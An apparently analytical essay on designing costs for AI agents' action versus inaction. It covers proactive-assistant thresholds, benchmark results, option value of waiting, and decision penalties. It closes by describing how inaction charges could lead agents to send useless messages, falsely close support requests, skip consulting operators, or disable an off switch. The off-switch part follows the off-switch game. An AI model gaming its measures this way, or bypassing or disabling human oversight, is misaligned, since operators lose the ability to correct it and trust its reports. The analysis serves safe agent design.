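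A model trained in a game that paused while it thought never made a bad move, but at the fastest pace it was always too late. A fixed limit on thinking removed every failure by inaction, but replaced most of them with bad moves. The model that learned when to stop thinking still failed in both ways, but won far more often when time was short. With 400 tokens per step, the fixed limit did slightly better, so learning when to stop is most useful at faster paces.

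AgileThinker, built on the model that had trained in waiting games, earned an average of only 18 percent of the available reward on unfamiliar tasks, no more than that model earned alone. This suggests that a second model can't make up for reasoning that is too slow to be useful. It doesn't contradict the results of Wen and colleagues, whose models were much larger and had at least 4,000 tokens per step.

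Most of the improvement came from training in a game that kept moving. In Snake, at 50 tokens per step, this alone raised the score on familiar tasks from 0.02 to 0.55. Showing the model new states as it reasoned raised it to 0.60, and gradually increasing the pace raised it to 0.85. Increasing the pace requires control over the environment's speed, which a designer has in a simulator but not on a real road.

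## What happens when language-model agents face these costs?

A language model doesn't weigh the cost of acting against the cost of not acting unless something makes it do so. A designer can build the costs into an external rule that determines when the model may act, or state them in the model's instructions and hope the model takes them into account. Many tests do neither and only record whether an agent acts too often, too rarely or at the wrong moment.

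### A threshold built from two probabilities

PRISM uses an external rule to control both when an assistant speaks and how long it thinks first. Fu and colleagues designed it for assistants that watch someone work and offer help unasked. The rule needs estimates of n, the probability that the user needs help, and a, the probability that the user would accept an offer. F is the cost of a false alarm, meaning an offer that the user turns down. M is the cost of staying silent when the user needed help and would have accepted it.

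An offer has an expected cost of (1 − a)F. Silence costs M only if the user both needs help and would accept it. The rule puts the chance of that at a × n, so silence has an expected cost of anM. Offering help is at least as cheap when (1 − a)F ≤ anM, which rearranges to

a ≥ F / (F + nM).

If the user certainly needs help, n is 1 and this is the ordinary action threshold. The threshold rises as the need becomes less likely. Suppose F is 1, M is 2, and a programmer has a 0.5 chance of accepting an offer. If the chance that she needs help is 0.9, the threshold is 1/2.8, or 0.36, so the assistant speaks. If that chance is 0.2, the threshold is 1/1.4, or 0.71, so the assistant stays silent.

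Multiplying a by n is correct only if need and acceptance are independent, and people probably accept help more often when they need it. If the programmer accepts help exactly when she needs it, and the chance of each is 0.5, the chance of both is 0.5, not 0.25. Silence then has an expected cost of 1, but the rule gives 0.5, so the assistant stays silent too often.

The same rule in odds form is a/(1 − a) ≥ F/(nM). The appendix to the PRISM paper inverts the right-hand side to nM/F. With that version, the assistant in the example would stay silent when the programmer probably needs help and speak when she probably doesn't. This may be more than a misprint, because Fu and colleagues describe the inverted threshold as the default in their code. According to a footnote about one of their summary measures, all reported results use it.

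### Thinking only near the threshold

PRISM starts with quick estimates of both probabilities. If the estimate of a is within 0.1 of the threshold, the assistant makes one slower pass with more reasoning before it decides. With a threshold of 0.5, an estimate of 0.55 triggers the slower pass, while at 0.8 the assistant speaks at once.

This is a rough substitute for the value of computation, since more thought is useful only if it can change the decision. But a fixed margin doesn't depend on how far the slow pass usually moves the estimate. If the quick estimate is 0.8 and the truth is 0.3, the assistant never runs the slow pass. The rule also has no delay cost, even though training penalizes the assistant for long reasoning, so a user who needs an answer immediately has to wait for the slow pass like anyone else.

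Fu and colleagues tested PRISM on 233 held-out clips from ProactiveBench, a collection of user activity in coding, writing and daily life. For the assistant, they trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on selected outputs from a larger one, DeepSeek-R1. A panel of three language models judged whether the user needed help and would have accepted it. The panel included DeepSeek-R1 itself, but the panel agreed with the majority of seven human volunteers on 89 percent of sampled events.

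The table compares three ways of using the slow pass. F1 combines precision, the share of offers that were wanted, with recall, the share of wanted offers that the assistant made. A perfect score is 100. The assistant completed 95 percent of its decisions within the latency shown.

| Slow pass | F1 | Unwanted offers | 95th-percentile latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 83.1 | 28.9% | 176 ms |
| Always | 86.8 | 24.8% | 312 ms |
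| Only near the threshold | 88.2 | 21.2% | 196 ms |

The selective version used the slow pass in about 11 percent of cases. It had the best F1 and took only 20 milliseconds longer than the fast version. (The F1 for always thinking slowly should be about 85.8, judging by its precision and recall.)

The gain is less secure than it looks. Fu and colleagues tried margins of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15 and reported the best one, apparently on the same clips they used to choose it. The five-point gain over the fast version appears only when the penalty for a miss is twice that for a false alarm. At the other three ratios of F to M they tested, the same margin changed F1 by between zero and 1.4 points. Thinking selectively also beat thinking every time, which is odd. The slow pass may make some easy decisions worse, but with 233 clips the difference could be chance.

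Fu and colleagues use "false-alarm rate" for the share of offers that are unwanted. The term usually means the share of moments when no help is wanted at which the assistant makes an offer anyway. Suppose a user wants help at 90 moments out of 100, and an assistant makes an offer at all 100. Its false-alarm rate is 10 percent by Fu and colleagues' definition but 100 percent by the usual one, because it interrupted the user at all 10 moments when no help was wanted.

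The fast version seems to have behaved much like this. It never stayed silent when an offer was wanted, but it was wrong on 28.9 percent of events, and the same percentage of its offers were unwanted. Those two figures can match only if it made an offer at practically every event. By the same arithmetic, the selective version stayed silent at only 2 or 3 percent of events, so most of its improvement must have come from better suggestions rather than from silence. However, a second set of results for what looks like the same setting gives an F1 of 84.4 and implies silence at about 31 percent of events, so it isn't clear how often the rule kept the assistant silent.

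### Changing the costs in the rule

PRISM is one of the few systems for which researchers varied the costs on both sides. Fu and colleagues changed the ratio of F to M without retraining the assistant:

| False alarm : missed help | Wanted offers made | Unwanted offers | Slow pass used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 4 | 100% | 29.6% | 15.5% |
| 1 : 2 | 100% | 26.9% | 13.5% |
| 1 : 1 | 98.9% | 27.6% | 11.2% |
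| 1.2 : 1 | 89.6% | 23.2% | 10.0% |

(The unwanted share here is 100 percent minus the reported precision, because the separate figure for the 1 : 1 ratio doesn't match its precision.)

As the penalty for false alarms rose relative to the penalty for misses, the assistant missed more chances to help and made a smaller share of unwanted offers overall. The effect was modest. Even when the relative penalty for a miss had fallen to about a fifth of its starting value, the assistant still made nine in ten of the wanted offers. Most of its estimates of the chance of acceptance were probably well above the threshold at every ratio.

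Fu and colleagues also tested the original Qwen3-8B, without special training or correction of its probabilities. A fixed threshold of 0.5 did best, with an F1 of 80.7. A threshold based on both the costs and the estimated need scored 70.3, and one based on the costs alone scored 46.8. Fu and colleagues attribute this to poor calibration, which is plausible because a threshold calculated from unreliable probabilities can do worse than a simple guess.

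The inverted formula is another possible explanation. Because n can't exceed 1, F/(F + nM) is never lower than F/(F + M). A rule that takes need into account should therefore make no more offers than one that ignores it, and so catch no more of the wanted ones. But in this test it caught 72 percent of them, while the rule that ignored need caught 39 percent, which is the order the inverted formula would produce. The results for different cost ratios, however, fit the correct formula, since raising F made the assistant speak less. Fu and colleagues may have used different versions of the formula in different tests. If so, the poor results with cost-based thresholds show little about calibration.

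Their other tests suggest that the trained assistant tolerates moderate errors in its probabilities. Correcting the probabilities after training reduced the share of unwanted offers only from 25.2 to 22.9 percent. Large errors mattered more. When the researchers deliberately made the assistant far too pessimistic, it made only 37 percent of the wanted offers. When they made it far too optimistic, 47 percent of its offers were unwanted.

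Fu and colleagues acknowledge that they keep their costs fixed throughout an interaction. In reality, a missed chance to help does more harm as a deadline approaches, and an interruption is less disruptive when the user is visibly stuck.

### A price stated in words

Designers can also tell a model what an intervention costs and let it decide whether to intervene. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* tested this with Claude Opus 4.8 as a monitor of conversations between AI agents. In each conversation, one agent insulted another while asking it for help with code. The monitor could let the conversation continue at no cost, intervene, or stop it. The researchers told the monitor that intervening would leave some number of other conversations unreviewed at the end of its shift, and they varied that number.

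| Conversations left unreviewed | Interventions |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 92% |
| 10 | 68% |
| 30 | 48% |
| 60 | 35% |
| 100 | 28% |
| 200 | 18% |

The monitor does seem to have considered the price. In runs without a price, it never mentioned the queue in its reasons. After the runs with prices from 30 to 200, the researchers asked it about its constraints, and it named the price all 480 times.

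The test varied only the cost of intervening, and the instructions assigned no cost to letting the abuse continue. A monitor that counted only the stated costs would therefore have stopped intervening at any cost above zero. The model often intervened anyway, which suggests that it assigned its own cost to inaction. It intervened about half the time when intervening cost 30 reviews, so it treated one intervention as worth roughly 30 reviews. Whether that is sensible depends on how much abuse the rest of the queue contains. If one in ten of the other conversations was just as abusive, leaving 30 unreviewed would mean missing three similar cases to deal with one.

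These results come from three of the six conversations tested. In the other three, the monitor intervened at least 80 percent of the time at every price, so the table covers only conversations chosen because the price made a difference. Other models also responded differently to the same price. In a version with only two options and a price of 30, the intervention rate was 24 percent for GPT-5.5, 68 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 97 percent for Grok 4.3. For one pairing of monitor and labelled agent, results differed by up to 35 percentage points between runs with identical settings. A designer who states a price in words therefore can't assume that two models, or even two runs, will respond to it in the same way.

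### When silence is the right answer

If no penalties are stated, an agent has to judge for itself when help is worth the interruption. *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) observed how ten models made this judgment, without varying any penalties. The models had access to simulated email, calendar, chat, contacts and payment apps, as well as files and a database. At various points in 400 scenarios, each model could look for information and then do nothing, alert the user, prepare something, or carry out an action such as sending a message. Twenty annotators judged 8,000 responses and could accept silence as the right response.

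The most common fault was acting too soon or going too far, and 61 percent of the responses that annotators rejected did one or both. Models rarely stayed silent when they should have helped, partly because some were hardly ever silent. The table shows five of the ten models, with all figures as percentages of each model's responses.

| Model | Silent | Wrongly silent | Acceptable overall |
|---|---|---|---|
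| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30.1 | 7.4 | 72.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 31.8 | 6.8 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.9 | 0.1 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.4 | 0.0 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.6 | 9.6 | 41.5 |

Qwen3.8-27B never stayed silent when it should have helped, but annotators rejected almost half of its responses. It would have received a perfect score if only missed help were penalized.

Pei and colleagues also compared pairs of models at the same moments, with one annotator judging both. Qwen3.8-27B intervened 27 percentage points more often than Qwen3.5-9B, and its responses were acceptable 14 points more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened 29 points more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but its responses were acceptable 15 points less often. Compared with Flash, Pro's rate of acceptable interventions was 6 points higher and its rate of acceptable silences was 21 points lower.

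The difference probably comes from how often each model was right to stay silent. Nearly half of Qwen3.5-9B's silences were mistakes, so it had a lot to gain by speaking more. Only about a quarter of Gemini 3.8 Flash's silences were mistakes, so speaking more mostly replaced good decisions with bad ones. A charge on inaction might therefore help the first model and harm the second. The comparison can't establish this because, as Pei and colleagues point out, the models in each pair also differ in other ways.

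Gemini 3.8 Flash's silences also show why a charge on inaction shouldn't treat silence as idleness. The model ran an average of 16.7 commands before a silence that annotators accepted, and 14.7 before an intervention they accepted. The figures come from different moments, but they suggest that it often chose silence deliberately, after at least as much work as it did before intervening.

Models that searched for more information tended to make better decisions. Across the ten models, the correlation between acceptability and the average number of rounds of searching was 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The same calculation for the amount of reasoning, using the published averages, gives about 0.5. Ten models are too few to be conclusive, and better models may simply search more. But the pattern also appeared among alerts that different models raised at the same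 moment. After adjusting for differences between the models, alerts were acceptable about 9 percentage points more often when the model had first looked at the contents of a file or database.

The scenarios were artificial, and users never reacted to the interventions. The results therefore don't show how often agents interrupt people unnecessarily in ordinary use, or whether a tenth interruption annoys a user more than the first.

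### Committing before the evidence is in

An agent can also choose the right action without checking that it is right. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, tested this with 656 tasks in areas such as customer service, healthcare and finance. Before refunding a duplicate charge, for example, an agent had to confirm that the charge was a duplicate and that the customer was eligible for a refund. A program checked whether the agent had obtained each required fact before acting. The researchers varied the evidence available to the agents, but not the costs of acting or waiting.

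The tests covered five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools and runs it step by step. In tasks where the right decision was to investigate and then do nothing, the agents stopped before finishing the investigation in 22 to 63 percent of runs, depending on the model and harness. In tasks that called for a single action, the agents acted before they had the evidence in 37 to 67 percent of the runs in which they tried to act. Once they had the evidence, nine of the ten model-harness combinations carried out the action correctly at least 93 percent of the time.

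Both kinds of agent decided too soon, one by doing nothing and the other by acting. A higher charge on inaction would push the first group to act, but wouldn't make it investigate. A higher charge on acting would discourage the second group from acting, but wouldn't make it investigate either. GLM-5.2's results show how little can be gained by trading one error for the other. With one harness, it acted too early in 66 percent of single-action tasks and failed to act in 1 percent. With the other harness, those figures were 29 and 37 percent. It completed just under a third of the tasks correctly with either harness.

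Agents judged much better when they were given the evidence than when they had to find it. Lin and colleagues gave three of the combinations the complete evidence for 100 tasks, along with a proposed action that was correct. The agents approved it 95 to 99 percent of the time. When they had to gather the evidence and carry out the action themselves, they succeeded on only 28 to 52 percent of the same tasks. This second job is also longer, so gathering evidence doesn't account for the whole gap.

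In another experiment on 43 tasks, the researchers made one decisive record unavailable. Agents then acted 37 to 45 percentage points less often, but they still acted in about half of the runs, 66 in total. In 65 of those 66 runs, they used the tool affected by the missing record at some point. This doesn't show that they asked for that record or knew it was missing before they acted.

The researchers also added a general statement of urgency to the task, the closest these experiments came to a charge for delay. It had no clear effect. DeepSeek-V4-Flash acted in 18 of 43 runs with the urgent wording and 23 without it, GLM-5.2 in 18 and 20, and Qwen3.8-Flash in 23 of 42 with and without it. With so few tasks, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Vague urgency may also influence agents less than a specific number like the one the conversation monitor received.

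In one of the published examples, an agent was right not to act but chose the wrong kind of inaction. A customer wanted a backdated refund, but proof of the cancellation was unavailable. Claude Opus 5 completed the required checks and made no refund, but it reported that the refund was blocked when it should have deferred the decision. Deferring would have left the request open in case the proof turned up.

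### Reasoning instead of acting

Agents can also make the opposite mistake and keep reasoning when they should act or look something up. *The Danger of Overthinking* (2025) scored 4,018 records of agents working on software problems for overthinking, meaning a tendency to rely on internal reasoning instead of interacting with the environment. Agents with higher scores solved fewer problems. Models trained to reason at length had overthinking scores nearly three times as high as those of other models, but the other models' success rate fell more steeply as their scores rose.

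This study observed behaviour and didn't penalise thinking or waiting. Hard problems might cause both long reasoning and failure, which would produce the same correlation even if overthinking did no harm. Another result partly controls for difficulty. The researchers had a model attempt each problem twice with little reasoning, then kept the attempt with the lower overthinking score. This solved 27.3 percent of the problems, almost as many as the model solved with extensive reasoning, and cost 43 percent less. Both attempts were at the same problem, so its difficulty can't explain which one had the lower score. But some of the success may come from having two attempts to choose from.

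The models in that study are now old, but later work has found related problems, mostly on questions with a fixed answer. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, sometimes abandoned correct answers to maths and science questions as they reasoned further. In about two-thirds of those changes, the model appeared to be genuinely reconsidering its answer. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) measures how much reasoning a model needs to reach a correct answer and what happens if it continues. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reports that performance often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer, and that models tend to think too long about easy problems and not long enough about hard ones. A uniform charge on thinking would reduce wasted reasoning on easy problems, but could also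 make models think even less about hard ones.

An agent can also spend time reasoning instead of making an observation that would settle the question. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes several such failures in a model that directs other tools, comparing its behaviour with explicit reasoning switched on and off. In one, the model reasoned through a calculation and gave a confident wrong answer, although it had correctly used a tool for running code when reasoning was off. In another, it concluded that an online document was inaccessible and gave up without searching for it. These are individual examples, so they don't show how common the problem is.

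A delay cost would not have prevented the second failure. Suppose the model takes ten seconds to decide that the document is out of reach, when a one-minute search would have found it. The delay cost stops accruing when the model reaches a decision, so giving up incurs a sixth of the charge for searching. The designer has to charge for the missing answer as well, or the model will do better by not searching.

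## When is waiting the better choice?

Some waiting is productive, and a charge on inaction can discourage it. Suppose an action will either gain 20 or lose 10, with equal probability, and the agent can't undo it. Acting now is worth 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 10, or 5. If the agent waits one step, it will learn which case holds and can act only in the good one. That is worth 0.5 × 20, or 10, minus the charge k for waiting:

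acting now: 5

waiting one step: 10 − k

The agent should wait as long as k, the charge for waiting, is below 5. A higher charge makes it act at once and lose 10 half the time, a loss that one more step would have prevented. Before the charge is subtracted, waiting gains the agent 5. This gain from keeping a choice open until more is known is called the option value of waiting.

A much smaller inaction charge can stop the agent from waiting if the charge is flat, because a flat charge continues after the agent has rightly decided not to act. Suppose the agent is charged k per step for ten steps unless it acts. Waiting one step then adds k for certain and another 9k in the bad case, an average of 5.5k, so the agent waits only if k is below about 0.91. If delay does harm only when action was needed, and the charge matches that harm, the agent incurs it only in the good case. Waiting is then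 worth 0.5 × (20 − k), and the agent waits for any k up to 10.

### Irreversible choices in economics

Economists developed the idea in the 1970s, in work on land and public projects. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the choice between developing a piece of land and preserving it. As Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, later set out the model, the owner can develop the land now or in a second period. Development is permanent, and its later benefits are uncertain now but become known before the second period. The option value is

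E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve]),

where E means the average over the possible outcomes. The first term is for an owner who sees the outcome and then picks the better use. The second is for an owner who picks the use that looks better on average. If developing gains 20 or loses 10 and preserving is worth 0, the terms are 10 and 5. The difference can't be negative, because choosing after seeing the outcome is never worse than choosing before.

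Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, examined a plan for a ring road around Paris that would have destroyed public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk. An agent that compares averages and ignores what it could learn is therefore already too quick to act, and a charge on inaction makes this worse.

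Waiting can be worthwhile even when the delay causes a loss. Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book on investment gives the example of a factory that makes one widget a year forever. Suppose the factory costs 900 to build, the interest rate is 10 percent, and a widget sells for 100 this year. Next year the price will move to either 150 or 50, with equal probability, and stay there. Building now brings in 100 this year and an average of 100 a year afterwards, worth 1,100 in total, so the expected profit is 200. An investor who waits a year loses the first 100 but builds only if the price rises, in which case the profit is 1,650 − 900, or 750. Multiplying this by the one-half chance of a rise and discounting it by a year gives an expected profit of about 341, so waiting is better.

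Fisher argued that this option value and the one for land are equivalent, but Traeger's *What's the Option?* sets out differences between them. One difference appears whenever delay loses something. Suppose acting at once in the original example brings an extra 2, making it worth 7. If the agent has chosen to wait, learning still raises its result from 5 to 10, a gain of 5. But being allowed to wait raises its best result only from 7 to 10, a gain of 3. A designer who wants the agent to still wait here has to keep any added charge below 3, because waiting already gives up the extra 2.

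### How bad could the news be?

Bernanke's rule in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) is that an investor should commit only if the cost of delay is greater than the chance that new information will show the commitment to be a mistake, multiplied by the size of the mistake. In the example, this product is 0.5 × 10, or 5, the same limit as before.

The limit on the charge in this rule doesn't depend on the size of the possible gain. If the action could gain 200 instead of 20, acting now would be worth 95 and waiting 100 − k, so the limit would still be 5. A large expected benefit is therefore not enough to justify acting at once. Bernanke points out that an investor may be right to postpone a project with an enormous expected profit while going ahead with one whose expected profit is small.

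The agent's confidence also matters. Bernanke pictures an investor's belief as an urn of black and white marbles, in which the share of white marbles is the estimated chance of a good outcome. Each observation adds one marble. If three of four marbles are white, adding a black one lowers the estimate from 75 to 60 percent, but if 75 of 100 are white, the estimate falls only to 74.3 percent. The estimate starts at 75 percent in both cases, but an investor with four marbles has more reason to wait because the next observation could change the decision.

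The table shows how changes to the original example affect the limit on the charge.

| Change | Acting now | Waiting, before the charge | Highest charge that preserves waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| The action gains 40 or loses 30 | 5 | 20 | 15 |
| The agent can undo the action for 4 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| The agent can undo the action for free | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| The new information is right 80% of the time | 5 | 7 | 2 |
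| Waiting brings no information | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| The opportunity has a 50% chance of disappearing | 5 | 5 | 0 |

If the agent loses nothing by undoing an action, it can act now, see the result and undo the action in the bad case. This assumes that acting reveals as much as waiting and that the agent can undo the action before the loss in the bad case occurs. If the agent would lose 10 or more by undoing the action, doing so is no better than accepting the loss in the bad case, and the limit returns to 5.

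Waiting helps only if the information it brings could change the decision. If a report is 80 percent reliable, an unfavorable one lowers the expected value of acting to −4, so the agent declines. If it is only two-thirds reliable, an unfavorable one lowers the value to zero, and waiting gains nothing. Uncertainty alone is no reason to wait. As Bernanke notes, uncertainty that won't soon shrink doesn't affect the decision.

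Doing nothing can be irreversible too. Suppose the valve agent estimates a 0.05 chance that the pipe has burst and needs a minute to check. A burst would do all 90 of its damage within that minute, while closing the valve for a minute on a sound pipe would lose only 1. The expected loss during the check is 4.5 if the valve stays open and 0.95 if it is closed. The agent should therefore close the valve before checking, even though 0.05 is below the usual action threshold of 0.10, and it can reopen the valve if the pipe is sound.

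The case for caution is also less general when an agent can choose how much to act, for example by developing only part of the land. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the prospect of learning doesn't always favour the more flexible choice, for instance when decision-makers are very unwilling to accept less now for more later.

### Waiting to save effort

An agent may also have good reason to wait when it has nothing to learn. A cook who has put soup on the stove gains nothing by deciding every second to leave it there. In *Let it Cook*, Watson, Krishna and colleagues (2026) trained agents to find such periods. At each decision, the agent could take an ordinary step or commit to waiting for a set number of steps, such as 5 or 15. It didn't look at its surroundings or compute anything while waiting.

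The agent incurred a charge of 1 for every decision, including a decision to wait. A 15-step wait counted as one decision, so long waits reduced the total charge. Watson and colleagues used a lexicographic ordering, in which a policy with a better task score always ranked higher and the number of decisions only broke ties. Finishing in 33 steps with 25 decisions therefore beat finishing in 33 steps with 33 decisions, and also beat finishing in 37 steps with 23.

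Their algorithm, LQ-Learning, keeps two running estimates for each option in each situation. Q⁰ is the task reward the agent can expect from then on. Q¹ is the number of decisions it will still have to make, counted as a negative. The agent learns as follows:

1. It finds every option whose Q⁰ is within a small tolerance of the best. The tolerance was 0.001 in the household tasks.
2. Among those, it usually picks the option with the highest Q¹. In the household tasks, it tried a random option 5 percent of the time during training.
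3. When the step or wait ends, it moves Q⁰ towards the reward it has just collected plus the best Q⁰ in the new situation.
4. It moves Q¹ towards −1 plus the Q¹ of the option it would choose next.

Without the tolerance, a tiny error in Q⁰ could rule out a wait that is really just as good as acting.

Watson and colleagues tested this on three cooking tasks, a coffee-making task and three control problems: Pong, balancing a pole on a cart, and driving an underpowered car up a hill. In the basic cooking task, the agent made two five-step waits in 33 steps. The soup took 18 steps to cook, but the agent didn't use the 15-step wait because it fetched a dish in the meantime. In Pong and pole balancing, the agent waited more than half of the time on average, with almost no loss in performance. The hill task offered few chances to wait, because the car had to keep rocking back and forth to build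 up speed. In the coffee task, the agent hardly waited, averaging 45.1 decisions in 45.5 steps.

The researchers also added waiting to agents that already knew how to do a task, using a second policy that decided at each point whether the original agent should move or wait. A trained Pong player then needed only about 30 decisions in 94 steps. A handwritten coffee-making program took 54 steps, including time spent idle while the machine ran. After the second policy identified a 15-step wait, a scheduler could send the agent to fetch sugar during it, which cut the total to 45 steps, compared with a best possible total of 41.

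### Choosing a price or an order

The more common approach is to subtract a penalty of λ points from the task score for every decision, with λ chosen by the designer. Watson and colleagues tried many values of λ. The table shows the average number of steps taken, where fewer is better. In every task except Pong, an average of 200 means the agent always ran out of time.

| Task | Lexicographic | λ = 1 | λ = 5 | λ = 15 |
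|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook one soup | 33.0 | 33.0 | 37.0 | 37.0 |
| Cook two soups | 69.0 | 71.8 | 200 | 200 |
| Coffee | 45.5 | 45.8 | 49.0 | 200 |
| Pong | 94.4 | 94.2 | 95.2 | 118.4 |
| Car on a hill | 103.6 | 125.6 | 200 | 200 |

If the penalty for each decision, λ, is too high, the agent gives up on the task and repeatedly chooses the longest wait, which avoids most of the penalty. In the hill task, where the agent loses 1 point per step, agents trained without the decision penalty took about 104 steps and 98 decisions. Waiting until time ran out took 200 steps but only 10 decisions, so giving up scores better once λ is above about 1.1. In Pong, the same calculation gives a threshold of nearly 60, because a good player needs few decisions and the time limit is 1,000 steps. A designer would have to study each task to find its threshold.

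The lexicographic ordering needs no such penalty, but it can be too strict. In a version of the cooking task where the soup cooks more slowly, it produced policies that took 51 steps and about 34 decisions. A penalty of 5 led to 52 steps and 24 decisions. Making ten fewer decisions may be worth one extra step, but the ordering never allows that trade-off. A well-chosen penalty also did better in Pong. At λ = 1, the agent won slightly faster than under the ordering and made 27 decisions instead of 47.

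These experiments don't test the option value of waiting. The agent could see everything relevant, including how long the soup still had to cook, so waiting saved effort but revealed nothing hidden. Watson and colleagues expect their method to work well only when the agent has such a complete view.

A designer could still use the same ordering for a charge on inaction. The agent would first compare the expected results of acting and waiting, and the charge would matter only if they were equal within a set tolerance. In the opening example, waiting is worth 10 and acting 5, so no charge of this kind could make the agent act too soon. The charge could get a robot moving if it was stuck between two equal options. But if a planning mistake makes waiting look better by 0.1, the charge has no effect unless the tolerance is at least 0.1.

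### Silence as an action

An assistant that can offer help unasked faces the same choice whenever it considers speaking. Tang and colleagues define the value of silence, like that of the null action in LICRA, as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Because the assistant can still intervene later, this includes the value of anything it may learn in the meantime.

With a discount factor of 0.9, silence in the opening example is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and acting is worth 5, so the assistant waits. If it then learns that the case is good, acting is worth 20 and another step of silence is worth only 18, so it acts. A flat charge above 4 for the first silent step would have made it act too soon.

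This also explains why an assistant can't decide well from the probability of need alone. Two users may be equally likely to need help, but one will probably reveal more in the next minute while the other has a deadline. The assistant should wait with the first user and speak to the second. Tang and colleagues note that systems built on fixed rules or on labels for "help needed now" have trouble representing this difference.

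It is hard for an assistant to learn the value of silence from experience because it rarely finds out whether help it didn't offer would have been useful. Tang and colleagues suggest randomized trials in which the assistant either speaks or stays silent when both choices are reasonable. Existing evidence is thin, since 11 of the 13 representative datasets and studies they compare measured no outcomes for people, and none of the 13 followed the same individuals over a long period.

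Their model separates ordinary penalties from hard limits that no benefit can outweigh. Interruptions have a budget, which the assistant can treat as a penalty on each one, so a sufficiently useful message can justify an interruption. Permission is a hard limit, and so is the risk of severe harm. The model rules out any action whose chance of causing severe harm exceeds a fixed level. If that level is 1 percent, an action with a 2 percent chance is ruled out, however large its expected benefit.

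An assistant that isn't allowed to act may still be able to ask for permission. Some rules also forbid silence. For example, if a protocol requires the assistant to report an emergency, the option value of waiting no longer matters.

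## Can a charge on inaction make an agent meddlesome or hard to switch off?

An agent charged for inaction gains from anything that stops the charge, whether or not it helps anyone. It may keep busy with useless actions, or act without waiting for a person's answer. Depending on how the designer counts time, it may also gain by staying on when people want it off, or by switching itself off when they need it.

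### Token action

Suppose the designer charges the valve agent 0.3 for every minute without action, and a status message to the operator counts as an action. Each message wastes operator time worth 0.05. During a 100-minute watch over an intact pipe, the agent can avoid 30 in charges by sending 100 unnecessary messages. These waste operator time worth 5, and the operator may start to ignore messages, including one about a real leak.

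The designer could charge for messages too. Silence already has a charge of 0.3, so the charge per message has to be 0.35 for the agent to treat a message as 0.05 worse than silence. Only the difference matters, so the flat charge cancels out, and the effect is the same as charging 0.05 for a message and nothing for silence.

A better design charges the agent for unmet need, such as 3 for every minute a leak runs. Sending a status message then reduces the charge only if it helps stop the leak. The designer should not reward the agent for meeting needs instead, because an agent that received 10 for every leak it stopped would gain from having more leaks.

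This works only if the agent can't influence the measure of need. A support agent might be charged 0.1 for every minute a customer's request stays open. Solving a request takes 30 minutes, but marking it as solved without solving it takes almost no time and avoids a charge of 3. If auditors check one closed request in ten, the penalty for a false closure has to be above 30 to remove the gain. For the valve agent, the designer could use a gauge that the agent can't adjust and compare its readings with repair bills.

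### The price of asking

A flat charge also discourages an agent from deferring to its operator. Suppose the operator's answer would improve the agent's expected result by 3 but takes 20 steps to arrive. At 0.2 a step, the charge for waiting is 4, so the agent acts alone. That is the right choice if each step of delay does 0.2 of harm. But if the designer picked 0.2 only to prevent stalling, the charge has removed a useful check. The agent would consult the operator if the charge were below 0.15 a step, or if the answer came in fewer than 15 steps.

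The designer can suspend the charge on inaction while a question is pending. The agent then asks whenever an answer has any value. An agent with nothing to do can also avoid 4 in charges by asking a question whose answer it doesn't need. A fee of 1 per question, for the operator's time, still leaves it a gain of 3.

Suppose the designer replaces the flat charge with a charge of 1 for the operator's attention plus the actual harm from delay, say 0.05 a step. The total charge for the question is now 2, so the agent asks it. It doesn't ask questions worth less than 2, and an idle agent gains nothing by asking.

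Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed a similar choice in which the person may answer by switching the robot off. The robot is unsure of U, the value of its planned action to the person. It can bypass the person and act, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. A rational person who knows U allows the action if U is positive and switches the robot off if U is negative. Compared with the robot's best choice on its own, waiting gains

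Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

This has the same form as the option value of waiting, so it is never negative. It is above zero whenever the robot is unsure whether U is positive or negative. A robot that has the same goals as the person therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone.

The game puts no charge on waiting. If there is a charge C, the robot defers only when Δ is greater than C. In the earlier example, the action will either gain 20 or lose 10. At even odds, Δ is 5, so the robot still waits when the charge is 4. If it is 90 percent sure of the good case, acting alone is worth 17 and waiting is worth 18 before the charge, so Δ is only 1 and the robot acts alone. A charge on inaction can therefore remove human oversight first from the agents most confident in their plans, which are also the agents that most need oversight if their confidence is mistaken.

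Whether a robot should defer also depends on how good the person's judgment is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a car driving a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. If the person chooses wrongly one time in five, waiting is still better when the robot is 50 percent sure. But for the robot that is 90 percent sure, waiting is worth only 14.2, so it acts alone even without a charge on inaction. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that if the person isn't fully rational, a robot that is certain what the person wants will disable the switch.

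Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve this. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. Their result also assumes that the robot can learn about U only from the person. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, learn more, and then decide.

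### Charging for time spent switched off

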